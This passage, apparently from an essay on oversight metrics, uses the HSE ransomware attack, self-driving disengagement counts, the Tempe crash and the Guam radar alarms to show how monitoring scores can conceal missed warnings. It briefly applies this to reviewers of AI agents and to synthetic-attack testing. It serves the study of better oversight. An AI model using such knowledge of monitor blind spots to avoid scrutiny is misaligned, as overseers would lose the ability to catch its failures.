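The HSE responded quickly once the damage was obvious. Hospitals began reporting encrypted systems at 2:50 a.m. on May 14, and by 5:10 staff had decided to cut off the national health network. Disconnecting it on May 12 would have been hard to justify, because doctors and nurses rely on its systems. But the HSE could have sent someone to investigate the affected servers, which would have wasted a few hours of work if the warning turned out to be false. Under the threshold rule, a warning too weak to justify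 a shutdown can easily justify an investigation.

The two organisations that protected themselves are the best evidence that acting on the warnings could have worked. But their networks were much smaller, and PwC doesn't show that the HSE could have removed the attacker from its whole network in a day or two.

An interruption score would not have revealed this failure, because HSE security staff hardly interrupted anyone in the days before the attack. A recall score based only on alerts would not have revealed it either, because several alerts sounded. To find the problem, the HSE would have had to follow test warnings through to a decision, much as GovAI asks AI companies to do with synthetic attacks.

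### Miles per disengagement

Self-driving cars have had a public score, miles per disengagement, that is very similar to uninterrupted completion. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because the test driver takes over or the system hands back control. The score is the number of miles driven in autonomous mode divided by the number of disengagements. California used to require companies testing on its roads to report every disengagement, including routine and precautionary ones, so anyone could compare companies by this score.

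A higher score can mean that the car drives better, that the company tests on easier roads, or that its drivers wait longer before intervening. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles on the same roads, and each company's car makes five mistakes that would cause a crash if the driver didn't intervene. The first company's drivers intervene 40 times and catch all five mistakes. The second company's drivers intervene 10 times and catch four. The first company scores 250 miles per disengagement and the second scores 1,000, although only the second has had a crash.

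The Tempe crash shows how misleading a count of disengagements can be. The operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched off the software. The count would include that as one event, the same as a cautious driver taking over because of a parked truck. Every minute the operator spent watching the phone instead of intervening would have improved the score.

Holmstrom and Milgrom described the problem of rewarding only the measured part of a job. It is especially awkward here because the test driver is the monitor, so a company that wants a better score has a reason to discourage the takeovers it employs the driver to make. Engineers can still learn a lot from disengagements if they examine each one and ask what would have happened without it. The problem arises when people outside the company rank it by its total number of disengagements.

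California dropped disengagement reporting in the rules it adopted in April 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old rule counted any deactivation of autonomous mode, so the figures reflected companies' operating decisions and caution as well as real faults. Commenters had also argued that reporting routine deactivations could be a burden, and they proposed the measure that replaced disengagement reporting.

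Companies must now report cases in which a test driver takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction or deterioration that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The new rules also expand the data companies must regularly submit and let the department ask for details of particular incidents.

The change is an improvement because it removes the penalty for purely precautionary takeovers. But the new count still misses failures that the driver doesn't notice or act on, and it depends on what counts as a malfunction. In Tempe, Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software had followed its design, which didn't allow for a pedestrian crossing there. If an attentive operator had braked in time, a company might have argued that nothing had malfunctioned and left the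 takeover out of its report. Regulators would then have no record of a dangerous mistake that a person caught, which is one of the most useful kinds of evidence.

A better count would include every takeover that prevented a likely collision, whatever the technical reason. Companies could estimate this by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in. Regulators would need to check a sample of those simulations, because companies would be evaluating their own cars.

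### What investigations leave out

Accident reports start from disasters, but the FAA's survey after the Guam crash is a partial exception. The FAA checked every site, whether or not an aircraft had crashed there, and found others with missing or badly set warnings. However, it counted faulty settings, not flights that came too low without a warning.

Disasters can also point to opposite remedies. Suppose 100 radar sites silence their alarms, and over ten years one has a crash that an alarm would have prevented. Another 100 sites keep noisy alarms, and two have crashes because controllers have learned to ignore them. Investigators would rightly criticise the silencing of alarms in the first case and the excess of alarms in the other two. Someone who read only the first report would choose to keep the noisy alarms, which is the more dangerous policy here. To compare the policies, you need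 to know how many sites followed each and for how long.

Hindsight makes the right warning easy to pick out. PwC's timeline contains only a handful of events because PwC already knew which ones belonged to the attack. At the time, a security team might see the important message among hundreds or thousands of others. This is a reason to be careful about calling every missed alert obvious, though it doesn't excuse the HSE, which had a direct warning from one of its hospitals.

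The claim that a warning would have prevented a disaster is also a prediction about something that never happened. The claim about Guam rests on a simulation of the alarm and a judgment about how three sets of people would have reacted. The claim about Tempe rests partly on simulations by Volvo and Uber, each of which had an interest in how its system performed. Thatcham's track test makes Volvo's result more credible, but the NTSB report has no comparable support for Uber's.

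Air traffic authorities could fill some of these gaps by replaying stored radar data from ordinary days through the warnings they have suppressed. That would show how many aircraft had flown dangerously low and how many alerts would have been needless. The FAA could have done this on Guam at any time after February 1995, and a developer could do the same with the logs of an agent whose reviewer has become more lenient.

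The harm that quieter alarms prevent is harder to document than the harm they cause. If Uber's one-second wait ever kept a car from braking hard for a plastic bag with a truck behind it, there was no crash to investigate. The NTSB could establish what the wait did in one fatal crash, but it had no count of the collisions the wait may have prevented.
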